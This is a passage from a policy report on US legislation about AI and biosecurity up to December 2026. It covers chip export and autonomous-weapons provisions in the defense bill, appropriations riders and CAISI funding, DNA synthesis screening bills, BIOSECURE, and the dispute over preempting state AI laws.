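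None of the enacted provisions in the table regulates companies simply for developing frontier AI, and even section 1513 applies only to those that sell to the Pentagon. The same concerns repeatedly appear in milder provisions that apply to the government. Romney wanted mandatory security standards for developers, but Congress enacted NSA guidance. Moran wants companies to report dangerous activity by their models, while the fiscal 2027 drafts contain provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon.

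There are at least three plausible reasons why provisions about the Pentagon pass more easily. They don't need the Commerce Committee's consent, they are easier to justify as defense policy, and AI companies have little reason to fight a rule that binds only their customer. The record cannot show which reason matters most, especially since the strictest bills came too late for any serious attempt to attach them to the defense bill.

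The passage of COINS suggests, though it is only one example, that a duty on companies is more likely to become law when the executive branch has already imposed a similar one. That might help the MONITOR Act, which would also largely codify current practice. But an administration may prefer a practice it can change at will to a statute it has to follow.

### The fiscal 2027 bill in December 2026

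The chip bills now in the defense package are a good test of this idea. The best known is the AI OVERWATCH Act, also from Banks. His office says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the bill "codifies" President Trump's own restrictions on exports of the most advanced chips. Banks may have learned from the previous year, or at least found a better way to describe his bill to a Republican White House.

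The AI OVERWATCH bill would bar Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. The administration allows Nvidia's H200 chips, which are one generation older, into China case by case. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban could end as early as June 2028.

The other two bills are the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Together, the three bills cover AI chips and the equipment used to make them. A House amendment filed in June shows how chip security rules might work. It would require exported chips to have security mechanisms within a year of enactment (House Rules Committee, 2026).

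All three bills have broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group. In August, American Compass and two other right-leaning groups urged Speaker Johnson and Scalise to keep the bills in the final text (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*).

The bills address catastrophic risk only indirectly. Keeping advanced chips out of some countries could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities and leave fewer developers to supervise. But export limits do not require American developers to test their models or keep them under control. Most supporters defend the limits as a way to stay ahead of China.

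On autonomous weapons, the fiscal 2027 drafts build on several years of smaller steps. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Congress has gradually asked for more information about it:

- The fiscal 2024 act required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The fiscal 2025 act added annual reports on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons, through 2029.
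- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice, with reasons, within 30 days of any waiver of the directive's review process.

These provisions keep Congress informed about what the Pentagon is doing but do not restrict it. The directive is only department policy, so the executive branch can rewrite it. In June 2026, Trump ordered Hegseth to update it within 90 days and review it every year.

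The House draft would require an update within a year of enactment. That is slower than Trump's order, but the draft specifies more of the content, such as procedures to identify the human commander responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping each use of force. The Senate draft would go further and write a detailed policy into law. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate draft does not directly address the existing waiver process, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still skip reviews in urgent cases. They suggest an expiry date of one or two years so that Congress has to revisit the rules.

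These provisions can become law only if the whole package does, and it has been in trouble over matters unrelated to AI. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version 44 to 12 on June 4, and the Senate committee approved its version 18 to 9 on June 12, according to MeriTalk. On July 14, Senate Democrats blocked the bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House then passed its version by only 216 to 212, Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*.

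By early December, lawmakers were close to agreement on the defense bill but had no way to pass it in the Senate. Thune planned to combine it with a stopgap spending bill, a farm bill and other measures before government funding ran out on December 11. He took the first procedural step on December 3 (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The talks included a Democratic proposal to limit funding for offensive operations against Iran, and it was uncertain whether Trump and House Republicans would accept it.

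On December 7, the two chambers' Republican leaders still disagreed over whether to combine the stopgap and the defense bill. Senators were preparing to release the text of the combined package, but House leaders wanted to pass the stopgap alone that week and consider a separate package with the defense bill the week after, according to Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026). Senators were still discussing the contents with the White House, so the chip bills could be dropped, as GAIN AI was, even with every committee's consent. If the defense bill does not pass before the Congress ends on January 3, the chip limits and the rules on autonomous weapons will lapse too.

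## What can spending bills and their riders do?

Congress can use spending bills to fund AI testing and to stop agencies from taking particular actions, but it can't easily use them to put duties on AI developers. It has funded CAISI this way since fiscal 2024 without passing the bill that would establish the office in law. It has also blocked a category of biotechnology trials for more than a decade with a single rider. No spending act appears to contain a similar ban aimed at catastrophic AI risk.

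### Tools and chamber rules

| Tool | How long it lasts | Who controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of money | Usually one fiscal year, unless the act allows longer | Appropriations committees | $37 million for Manufacturing USA in the House's fiscal 2027 bill |
| Ban on using funds | Usually the fiscal year that the act covers | Appropriations committees and party leaders | Ban on considering embryo-editing trials |
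| Report language, which is not legally binding | The same fiscal year | Leaders of the appropriations subcommittees | Up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026 |
| Unrelated bill attached to an omnibus | Permanent, unless the text has an end date | Party leaders and the chairs with jurisdiction | AI in Government Act of 2020 |

Both chambers have rules against making policy in spending bills. House Rule XXI bars provisions in a regular appropriations bill that change existing law. It permits a "limitation," which withholds money from something the law otherwise allows, but a limitation cannot give officials new duties. A ban on using the bill's funds to buy a certain AI model would probably qualify as a limitation, but an order to the Commerce Department to test every frontier model would not. Senate Rule XVI similarly restricts policy amendments, but it does not cover provisions already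 in a bill when it arrives from the House.

The House can waive its rule, and for important bills it usually does. In January 2026, it took up a package that included the Commerce Department's fiscal 2026 funding. The special rule for the package waived every point of order against it and allowed no floor amendments, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 6938* (2026). Members had filed 40 amendments, none of them about AI. About half would have banned some use of funds, on subjects from Mexican wolves to painful experiments on cats and dogs, and several would have inserted the text of other bills. The House adopted the special rule 214 to 212, then passed the package 397 to 28, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

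The chamber rules therefore constrain ordinary members much more than the leaders who negotiate the final text. A member who wants an AI rider needs a senior appropriator to put it in the bill.

### CAISI's budget since fiscal 2024

CAISI's money has depended on report language, and the statute itself may specify little. The House Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2027 bill for the Commerce Department, *H.R. 8845* (2026), provides $1 billion for research at NIST as a single account and does not mention CAISI there. It does reserve $37 million by name for Manufacturing USA, a network of manufacturing research institutes.

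The instructions on CAISI appear in the explanatory statement that accompanies each enacted bill. The fiscal 2026 statement directs NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of its money on expanding its AI work through CAISI. Because the $10 million is a maximum, NIST could spend less than that on CAISI and still comply.

In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that instructions like these do not legally bind an agency that receives a lump sum. Agencies usually follow them anyway, because the same committees will write their next budget. The fiscal 2026 agreement also bars agencies from cutting a program listed in the statement without the committees' approval, according to Federal Budget IQ.

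| Fiscal year | Amount for CAISI | Source of the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement |
| 2025 | $10 million | Full-year continuing resolution, which kept earlier funding in place |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement |
| 2027, president's request | $28 million | NIST budget request |
| 2027, House bill | No separate amount in the NIST account | Committee bill, May 2026 |

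CAISI received $10 million a year for three years in a row, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. If a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing. In fiscal 2026, Congress put about $663 million into local projects through NIST's accounts, 66 times CAISI's share.

Still, appropriators gave CAISI its first $10 million in March 2024, months before Cruz helped block the bill to establish it in law. They did not need his consent in the same way, because a committee other than Commerce wrote the appropriation.

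For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked for a large increase in CAISI's funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the increase at $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million. The $11 million figure is $1 million higher than FedScoop's, perhaps because NIST counts some of its other research money. The increase would pay for analysis of advanced Chinese models and for tests of commercial AI systems, including tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Loss of control is not on the list. CAISI would grow while most of NIST shrank, because the same request would cut the agency's laboratory programs by 14%.

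The House committee's bill has slightly less for those programs than the president requested. The Senate bill would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which gives no figure for CAISI.

A separate bill, Jay Obernolte's H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in law and authorize funding for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved the bill in June. According to FedScoop, the vote was unanimous and the bill authorizes $20 million a year. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. At a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, he said the true figure was probably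 closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's top science official, agreed at the hearing that CAISI could use more resources. He said the government struggles to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry.

The $20 million figure could make it harder to give CAISI the $28 million the president requested, because House rules treat spending above an authorized amount as unauthorized. Leaders could waive the rule, but an appropriator who wanted to hold down CAISI's budget would have a new argument.

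The more immediate obstacle is that negotiators have not settled the fiscal 2027 amounts, and the government is running on a continuing resolution that expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. A continuing resolution generally holds spending at the previous year's rate, keeps existing riders in force and prevents agencies from starting new activities. Unless Congress makes an exception, another one would hold CAISI near $10 million, although the White House and members of both parties want to give it more.

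Spending bills can also fund the enforcement of companies' existing duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, would get $450 million under the House bill and $414.2 million under the Senate bill. If the chip limits in the defense package become law, how well the limits work will depend partly on the bureau's budget.

### The ban on embryo-editing trials

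Since fiscal 2016, Congress has kept the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering clinical trials that involve heritable genetic changes to human embryos. The ban first appeared in section 749 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016, in the agriculture division, which funds the FDA. Congress enacted it eight months after scientists in China reported editing human embryos in a laboratory.

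The ban first forbids the FDA to use the act's funds to acknowledge an application for such a trial. Under federal drug rules, a trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application unless the agency puts it on hold. With the funding restriction alone, the FDA might have been unable to stop the trial. A second sentence therefore treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never start. This arguably changes existing law instead of merely withholding money, in which case the provision would need a waiver of the House rule.

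The FDA rider is addressed to an agency, but it also restricts private clinics because nobody can lawfully run such a trial without going through the FDA. An older rider, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, has barred federal health funding since 1996 for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Privately funded laboratories can still do this research because they don't need federal permission.

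The need for annual renewal has weakened the FDA ban less than one might expect. In 2019, a House subcommittee left the ban out of its draft spending bill, and the full Appropriations Committee put it back within weeks. Continuing resolutions also extend the ban automatically. Its opponents have to persuade negotiators to remove it from a bill that most members want to pass for other reasons. But negotiators could drop it in closed talks, as they dropped GAIN AI from the defense bill.

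### The AI in Government Act of 2020

Congress can avoid annual renewal by attaching a whole bill to an omnibus. The House passed the AI in Government Act as a standalone bill in September 2020, but the Senate never held a floor vote on it. That December, congressional leaders included its text in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, as the first title of Division U. The omnibus also contained all 12 regular spending bills and a pandemic relief package.

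The act set up an AI center for five years in the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency. It also required the government's personnel office to identify the skills needed for federal AI work. Its main provision gave the White House budget office 270 days to issue guidance on how agencies should buy and use AI while protecting privacy, civil rights and national security.

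The budget office issued that guidance in March 2024, about two and a half years late. It required agencies to test AI that could affect people's safety or rights and to monitor it in use. The Trump administration replaced the guidance in April 2025. The law still requires the budget office to issue and update guidance, but each administration can largely decide its contents.

The act put no duties on AI developers and did not address catastrophic risk. Congressional leaders used the same route two years later for the PREVENT Pandemics Act. However, attaching a bill to an omnibus requires much the same consent as adding it to the defense bill, and Congress does not pass an omnibus every year. It funded fiscal 2025 through a continuing resolution and passed the fiscal 2026 bills in smaller packages.

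### Could a rider limit frontier AI?

There is little sign that anyone has seriously proposed a rider on catastrophic AI risk. In April 2026, more than two dozen organizations asked House appropriators to give NIST and CAISI more money, but did not ask for a funding ban.

The main reason is probably that a funding ban can only stop the government from doing something, while private companies build frontier models with their own money. Even if Congress barred every agency from spending money on approving new models, companies could still release them, because no statute requires approval. The FDA ban works only because Congress had already required permission for drug trials.

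The MONITOR Act would create such a requirement for advanced AI. Congress could then add a rider requiring the Commerce Department to treat applications for a certain kind of model as never received, which would block release while the rider was in force. Under the Romney bill, a rider that barred funding for reviews would have the opposite effect, because nobody could prohibit a release.

A rider could more easily restrict the government's own use of AI. The Markey-Lieu bill on nuclear launches, for example, could be added to a defense spending bill with few changes because it is already a funding ban.

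Appropriators could also set conditions on the AI that the government buys. Spending bills already bar agencies from awarding contracts to companies with unpaid federal taxes or felony convictions, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. These bans began in the Commerce Department's spending bill and now apply across the government. A similar rider could bar agencies from buying AI from any developer that had not let CAISI test its newest model. CAISI would need a much larger budget to run the tests, and the rider could not force testing on a company willing to give up federal sales. If officials had to make new judgments about which developers had complied, the rider would also need a waiver in the House.

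Riders are more useful to opponents of regulation. The House Appropriations Committee's report on its fiscal 2027 bill lists bans on enforcing several firearms rules, including one on pistol braces. Such a ban leaves a rule in place but stops the agency from spending money to enforce it. If Congress passed an AI testing law, opponents could try to suspend it the same way, one year at a time. They would need the votes to pass the spending bill, but they would not have to repeal the law. The SAFE AI Act's developer liability would be harder to suspend this way, because victims could sue without waiting for an agency to act.

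## Which biosecurity bills passed, and why?

Biosecurity is a useful comparison for AI because it also concerns rare disasters whose victims nobody can identify in advance. Since 2019, Congress has renewed the main pandemic preparedness law once, reorganized parts of the government's health system and restricted federal contractors' use of certain Chinese biotechnology companies. It has not required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what they are selling and to whom, although the checks are cheap and much of the industry wants the rule.

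### The preparedness law that lapsed

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 authorized most of the health department's emergency programs. One of them, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that protect against threats but have little commercial market. Congress renewed the law in 2013 and 2019, each time making changes prompted by recent emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025). The 2019 renewal came almost nine months after the previous authorization expired.

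Many provisions expired again in September 2023. That January, members of the responsible committees had called the renewal must-pass legislation, Axios (2023) reported, but the programs could continue without it. In July, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved two renewal bills on party-line votes, according to *House and Senate Committees Approve PAHPA Reauthorization Bills* by the AAMC, the association of US medical colleges. Democrats objected that the bills did nothing about drug shortages, the American Hospital Association (2023) reported. The Senate health committee approved its own version.

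By November 2023, talks on the pandemic preparedness bill were going badly. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023) doubted that leaders could agree on a package without placating conservatives such as Representative Chip Roy. More than 100 organizations asked Congress that month for a five-year renewal, and 126 signed a second letter in January 2024 that cited 17 years of bipartisan support, according to the AAMC.

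The renewal came closest to passing in December 2024, when negotiators included it in a health package attached to a stopgap spending bill. The package fell apart after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the spending bill, according to the Global Health Technologies Coalition's *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization*. The law was still overdue for renewal in February 2026. In *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, Murphy (2026) blames the slow progress on the size of the bill, which covers many programs.

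The lapse did limited damage because Congress extended several of the authorities in stopgap bills and appropriators kept funding some of the programs. This made renewal less urgent but left policy updates on hold, according to Axios' *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* (2024). An expiry date puts pressure on Congress only if something members care about stops on that date.

### What Congress did after Covid-19

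Congress passed one broad reform of pandemic policy in this period, the PREVENT Pandemics Act. Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr, the leaders of the Senate health committee, wrote it together, and their committee approved it 20 to 2 in March 2022. Congressional leaders included it in that December's omnibus spending act. The Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act* (2023) describes the law as the first set of cross-cutting preparedness reforms since the pandemic began. The act created a White House office for pandemic policy and required Senate confirmation for future directors of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

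The Biden administration wanted far more money than Congress would provide. In March 2021, it proposed $30 billion over four years for preparedness. That September, a White House plan called *American Pandemic Preparedness* put the full cost at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, mostly for vaccines, treatments, tests and early warning. Democrats tried to start funding this through budget reconciliation, which needs no Republican votes. The House version contained only a fraction of the money, and the bill died in the Senate. The smaller Inflation Reduction Act, which passed in August 2022, had no comparable preparedness fund.

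The president requested even more in his fiscal 2023 budget, $81.7 billion over five years, but Congress did not provide it. The request came to about $16 billion a year, well above the CDC's annual budget at the time.

Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, so a lack of attention cannot explain this result. One likely reason is that the preparedness money had to compete with other Democratic priorities, such as climate and child care, for space in a bill whose total size a few senators controlled. Those priorities had larger organized constituencies, and people would have noticed their benefits sooner. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness.

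The pandemic also reduced Congress's willingness to spend. Congress had committed trillions of dollars to Covid relief, and by 2022 it was struggling to agree even on funding for Covid vaccines and treatments. In March of that year, House leaders dropped $15.6 billion for the Covid response from a spending bill because Democratic members objected to taking part of it from aid promised to the states. When the preparedness law came up for renewal in 2023, resentment over the government's handling of Covid was another obstacle. The PREVENT Pandemics Act avoided most of these fights because it mainly changed how agencies were organized and did not depend on tens of billions of dollars in new money.

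### A commission with its own legislators

The fiscal 2022 NDAA created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology to advise Congress on how biotechnology affects national security. Senator Todd Young chairs it, and several other commissioners are sitting members of Congress, so they can introduce the commission's proposals themselves. The commission published its main report in April 2025.

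By August 2026, Congress had enacted 26 provisions that at least partly reflect recommendations from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, according to the commission's *NSCEB Monthly Newsletter* (2026). Members had also introduced 32 standalone bills based on the recommendations. The commission is counting its own successes, and a provision can count as a partial match even if it adopts very little of a recommendation. Even so, few advisory bodies have had that many provisions enacted within 16 months of their main report.

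The defense bill has been an important route for these proposals, and many of them help the biotechnology industry or the Pentagon. The fiscal 2027 drafts, for example, include prizes for military biotechnology research and a study of whether military product specifications disadvantage biotechnology products. The commission also supports DNA screening, but Congress has not required it.

### Why BIOSECURE passed on the second attempt

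The BIOSECURE Act shows that Congress can pass a biosecurity law that is expensive for American companies. It restricts federal agencies from contracting with a company that uses equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern" to carry out the contract, and it also covers federal grants. The law firm Goodwin warns in *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025) that companies that do not comply will lose all federal contract and grant funding.

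Early versions of the BIOSECURE Act named five Chinese companies. The House passed one version 306 to 81 in September 2024, but negotiators left it out of the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) attributes this partly to concerns that the targeted companies would not get due process.

The version that President Trump signed in December 2025 as section 851 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA names no companies. It covers companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and any others that the White House budget office designates under criteria in the law, according to Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). This answered the main public objection while keeping the same basic prohibition.

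The law also gives companies a long time to change suppliers. The budget office must publish its first list by December 18, 2026, and then has 180 days to issue guidance. Procurement officials have another year to revise their rules, and the ban on companies from the Pentagon's list begins 60 days after that, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Fiscal Year 2026 NDAA* (2025). If every office takes the full time allowed, the first restrictions will begin in August 2028.

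BIOSECURE focuses more on biological data and supply chains than on pandemics. It might reduce a rival's access to sensitive genetic data, but it would not stop someone in the United States from ordering pieces of a dangerous virus.

### How DNA screening works

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the DNA. Screening is meant to stop a would-be attacker from turning a design on a computer into physical material.

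Researchers made poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and private groups began writing screening software a few years later (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The federal government published voluntary guidance in 2010. By 2024, large providers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cites tests in which several US companies shipped fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

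Customers can get around screening by splitting an order among companies so that no single piece looks suspicious, or by buying a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory. AI tools can also design sequences that don't closely resemble anything on a list of known threats. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that rules based purely on such lists could soon become obsolete.

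Voluntary screening also lets companies that skip it undercut those that pay for it, even though screening costs little, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). This is the main reason parts of the industry want a mandate. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, lists several free screening tools.

The executive branch has partly filled the gap. A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from providers that screen. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and the White House issued the new policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and report flagged orders. Benchtop machines will have to refuse jobs that a verified screening system has not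 authorized. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who account for an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. It would probably also miss a person planning an attack, who is unlikely to seek federal funding.

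### The screening bills

Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act in July 2023. It would have required the health department to write screening rules for gene synthesis providers. The Senate referred the bill to its health committee, and the House referred it to Energy and Commerce. CongressDocket's *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* records no further action in the Senate. A milder bill from Senators John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd, which dealt with the voluntary guidance, also expired with that Congress.

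The main successor is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States:

- Providers would screen orders against a federal list of "sequences of concern" and verify each customer's identity and legitimacy.
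- They would be able to submit information on suspicious orders to a shared system that could detect split orders.
- Auditors would check their compliance, and testers would try to get dangerous orders past them at random intervals.
- Anyone who receives federal funds could buy only from a compliant provider.

Providers could offer established universities a faster review, and the rules would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. The attorney general could sue individuals who violate the rules for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. These penalties are small compared with the daily fines in the frontier AI bills.

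The text still needs work. It does not expressly require a provider to refuse a dangerous order or report it to the police, although the department's rules might. The enforcement clause also refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist. A markup would normally catch such mistakes, but in November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still saying that sponsors and committee leaders should combine the bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197. Representatives introduced that bill on August 31, and the House referred it to Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is aiming for enactment early in the next Congress.

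The only screening bill to pass a chamber is the voluntary one, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act. It would direct NIST to improve screening tools and organize a consortium to develop standards, and it would authorize $5 million a year through fiscal 2031. The House passed it under suspension of the rules on July 20, 2026. In a statement celebrating its passage, House Science Committee Chair Brian Babin highlighted the absence of "new federal mandates" (*Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*). The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee on July 21, according to BillTrack50, so that committee now has both the voluntary and the mandatory bill.

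Mehta and Hopkins list 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, including executive orders, reports, letters and bills. None of the 18 is a statute, and the only statute in their table comes from California.

### Bills on AI and biological risk

Proposals that address AI's effect on biological threats have made less progress. The Markey-Budd bill of 2023, which would have required only a study, never got past referral to committee. House subcommittees held hearings on AI and biosecurity in December 2025 and on biotechnology and biosecurity in September 2026. Members of the House's biotechnology caucus named AI-enabled gene synthesis as a priority, but they do not plan to push new legislation before the end of the year, according to Legis1.

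The most promising text is in the Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. Section 1654 would require the Pentagon to develop a framework for biosecurity risks from AI models and forbid it to buy models that are inconsistent with the framework, according to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). Like the Pentagon's other AI rules, it would affect developers only if they supply the Pentagon. Section 882 would bar certain entities that work with the Pentagon from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern. *Synthetic DNA Sequences Targeted for Export Controls* reports that a separate Cotton bill with a similar goal would require export licenses for sending digital DNA sequences to countries such as China and Russia.

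### Five possible explanations

The table compares the main bills on five features that might help a bill pass. Some entries are judgments, especially those on whether an agency wanted the power.

| Bill | Expiring program | Home committee | Agency that wants the power | Foreign target | Cost to US firms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness renewal, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Low | Enacted |
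| Preparedness renewal, 2023 onward | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Low | Stalled |
| PREVENT Pandemics Act | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly no | Low | Enacted, 2022 |
| BIOSECURE Act | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | High for some | Failed in 2024, enacted in 2025 |
| Voluntary screening standards | No | Yes | Probably | No | None | Passed the House |
| Mandatory screening | No | Changed in the Senate | Partly | No | Low | Stalled |

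The preparedness law was due to expire in both periods, but Congress renewed it in only one. The 2023 deadline may have prompted committees to start work, but funding continued after the deadline, so members were under less pressure to agree.

The Senate health committee passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act because its two leaders wrote the bill together. The House committee had jurisdiction over the 2023 renewal but split along party lines. Agreement between a committee's leaders therefore seems to matter more than clear jurisdiction. Mandatory screening has had neither for long, because its sponsors moved responsibility for it from the health department to Commerce, and the Senate bill changed committees accordingly.

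Trump's 2025 order sought to extend screening beyond federally funded research, so the White House is at least sympathetic to the goal of the screening bills. But agencies can impose most of the rule through grant conditions, which removes some of the pressure on Congress to act. The COINS Act suggests that Congress readily enacts duties the executive branch already imposes. The screening bills, which have not passed, are only a partial counterexample because they would extend an existing duty to new customers.

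BIOSECURE probably benefited from targeting a foreign adversary, China, because supporters could present it as a defense measure, but the bill still failed in 2024. GAIN AI, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones, was left out of the defense act that included BIOSECURE.

**Cost to domestic firms** is the weakest explanation. BIOSECURE could force drug companies to replace major suppliers, yet it became law. Screening is cheap, and leading DNA companies support a mandate, but no committee has approved one. A low cost may prevent strong opposition without giving anyone a reason to give the bill floor time.

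Six bills are too few to distinguish among five explanations, just as three enacted AI bills were too few in the 150-bill dataset. The two bills that Congress considered more than once are better evidence, because much stayed the same between attempts. The preparedness law passed at first but later failed, even though it kept all five features. BIOSECURE initially failed, then passed after its sponsors removed the company names, with its target and basic prohibition unchanged. In both cases, the details of the text and the politics at the time must have mattered in ways the table does not show.

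It is also too early to call the Cotton-Klobuchar bill a failure like the 2023 screening bill. It will be 11 months old when it expires on January 3, while BIOSECURE took about two years and a second Congress to pass.

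## How has the dispute over state AI laws held up federal bills?

Under the most ambitious bipartisan AI proposal of 2026, developers of frontier models would take on federal safety duties, and in exchange Congress would stop states from imposing certain duties of their own. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption.

Republicans who want to override state AI laws need Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Democrats who want binding safety duties need President Trump's signature, so each side has a reason to trade. But broad preemption drove away Democrats, safety groups and state legislators from both parties, and the White House was skeptical of strict duties on companies.

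### One national rule or the existing state rules

A developer trains a model once and then offers it in every state, so the model has to satisfy every state's laws. In practice, the strictest state can set the rule for the whole country. Supporters of preemption argue that this raises compliance costs and slows American companies. Some supporters are Democrats, including Representative Scott Peters, who wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork," according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

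The patchwork of state laws on catastrophic risk is still small. Three states have passed laws on frontier models: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Their transparency rules are substantially identical, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). But California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). A company can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The cost argument is probably stronger for laws on chatbots, hiring and other uses of AI, and it will get stronger for frontier models if the states' rules diverge.

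The main argument against preemption is that these state laws are the only binding US statutes written for frontier models. If Congress replaced them with weak or unenforced duties, the public would be less protected. Khan and colleagues also found that states pass a far larger share of their AI bills than Congress does.

The existing state laws require little of companies, however. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with the California law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. If Congress overrode state laws, the larger loss would be the stricter laws that states might pass in the next few years.

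### Preemption with nothing in return

Republicans first tried to get preemption without offering anything in return. In 2025, they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget reconciliation bill, which could pass the Senate without Democratic votes. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Bullock writes that it would have replaced those laws with essentially nothing.

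To satisfy the Byrd rule, Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Negotiators also shortened it from ten years to five. The compromise collapsed, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

That vote overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to lose. Almost no one still defended this version, but many of the 99 senators might have accepted a narrower limit on state laws, or one paired with federal rules.

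The second attempt came that fall. In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the fiscal 2026 defense bill (NDAA), but the negotiators left it out. The bill normally needs Democratic votes in the Senate, so this route still required a compromise.

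Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration had to rely on pressure. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state rules and threatened to withhold federal money, and the White House also pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

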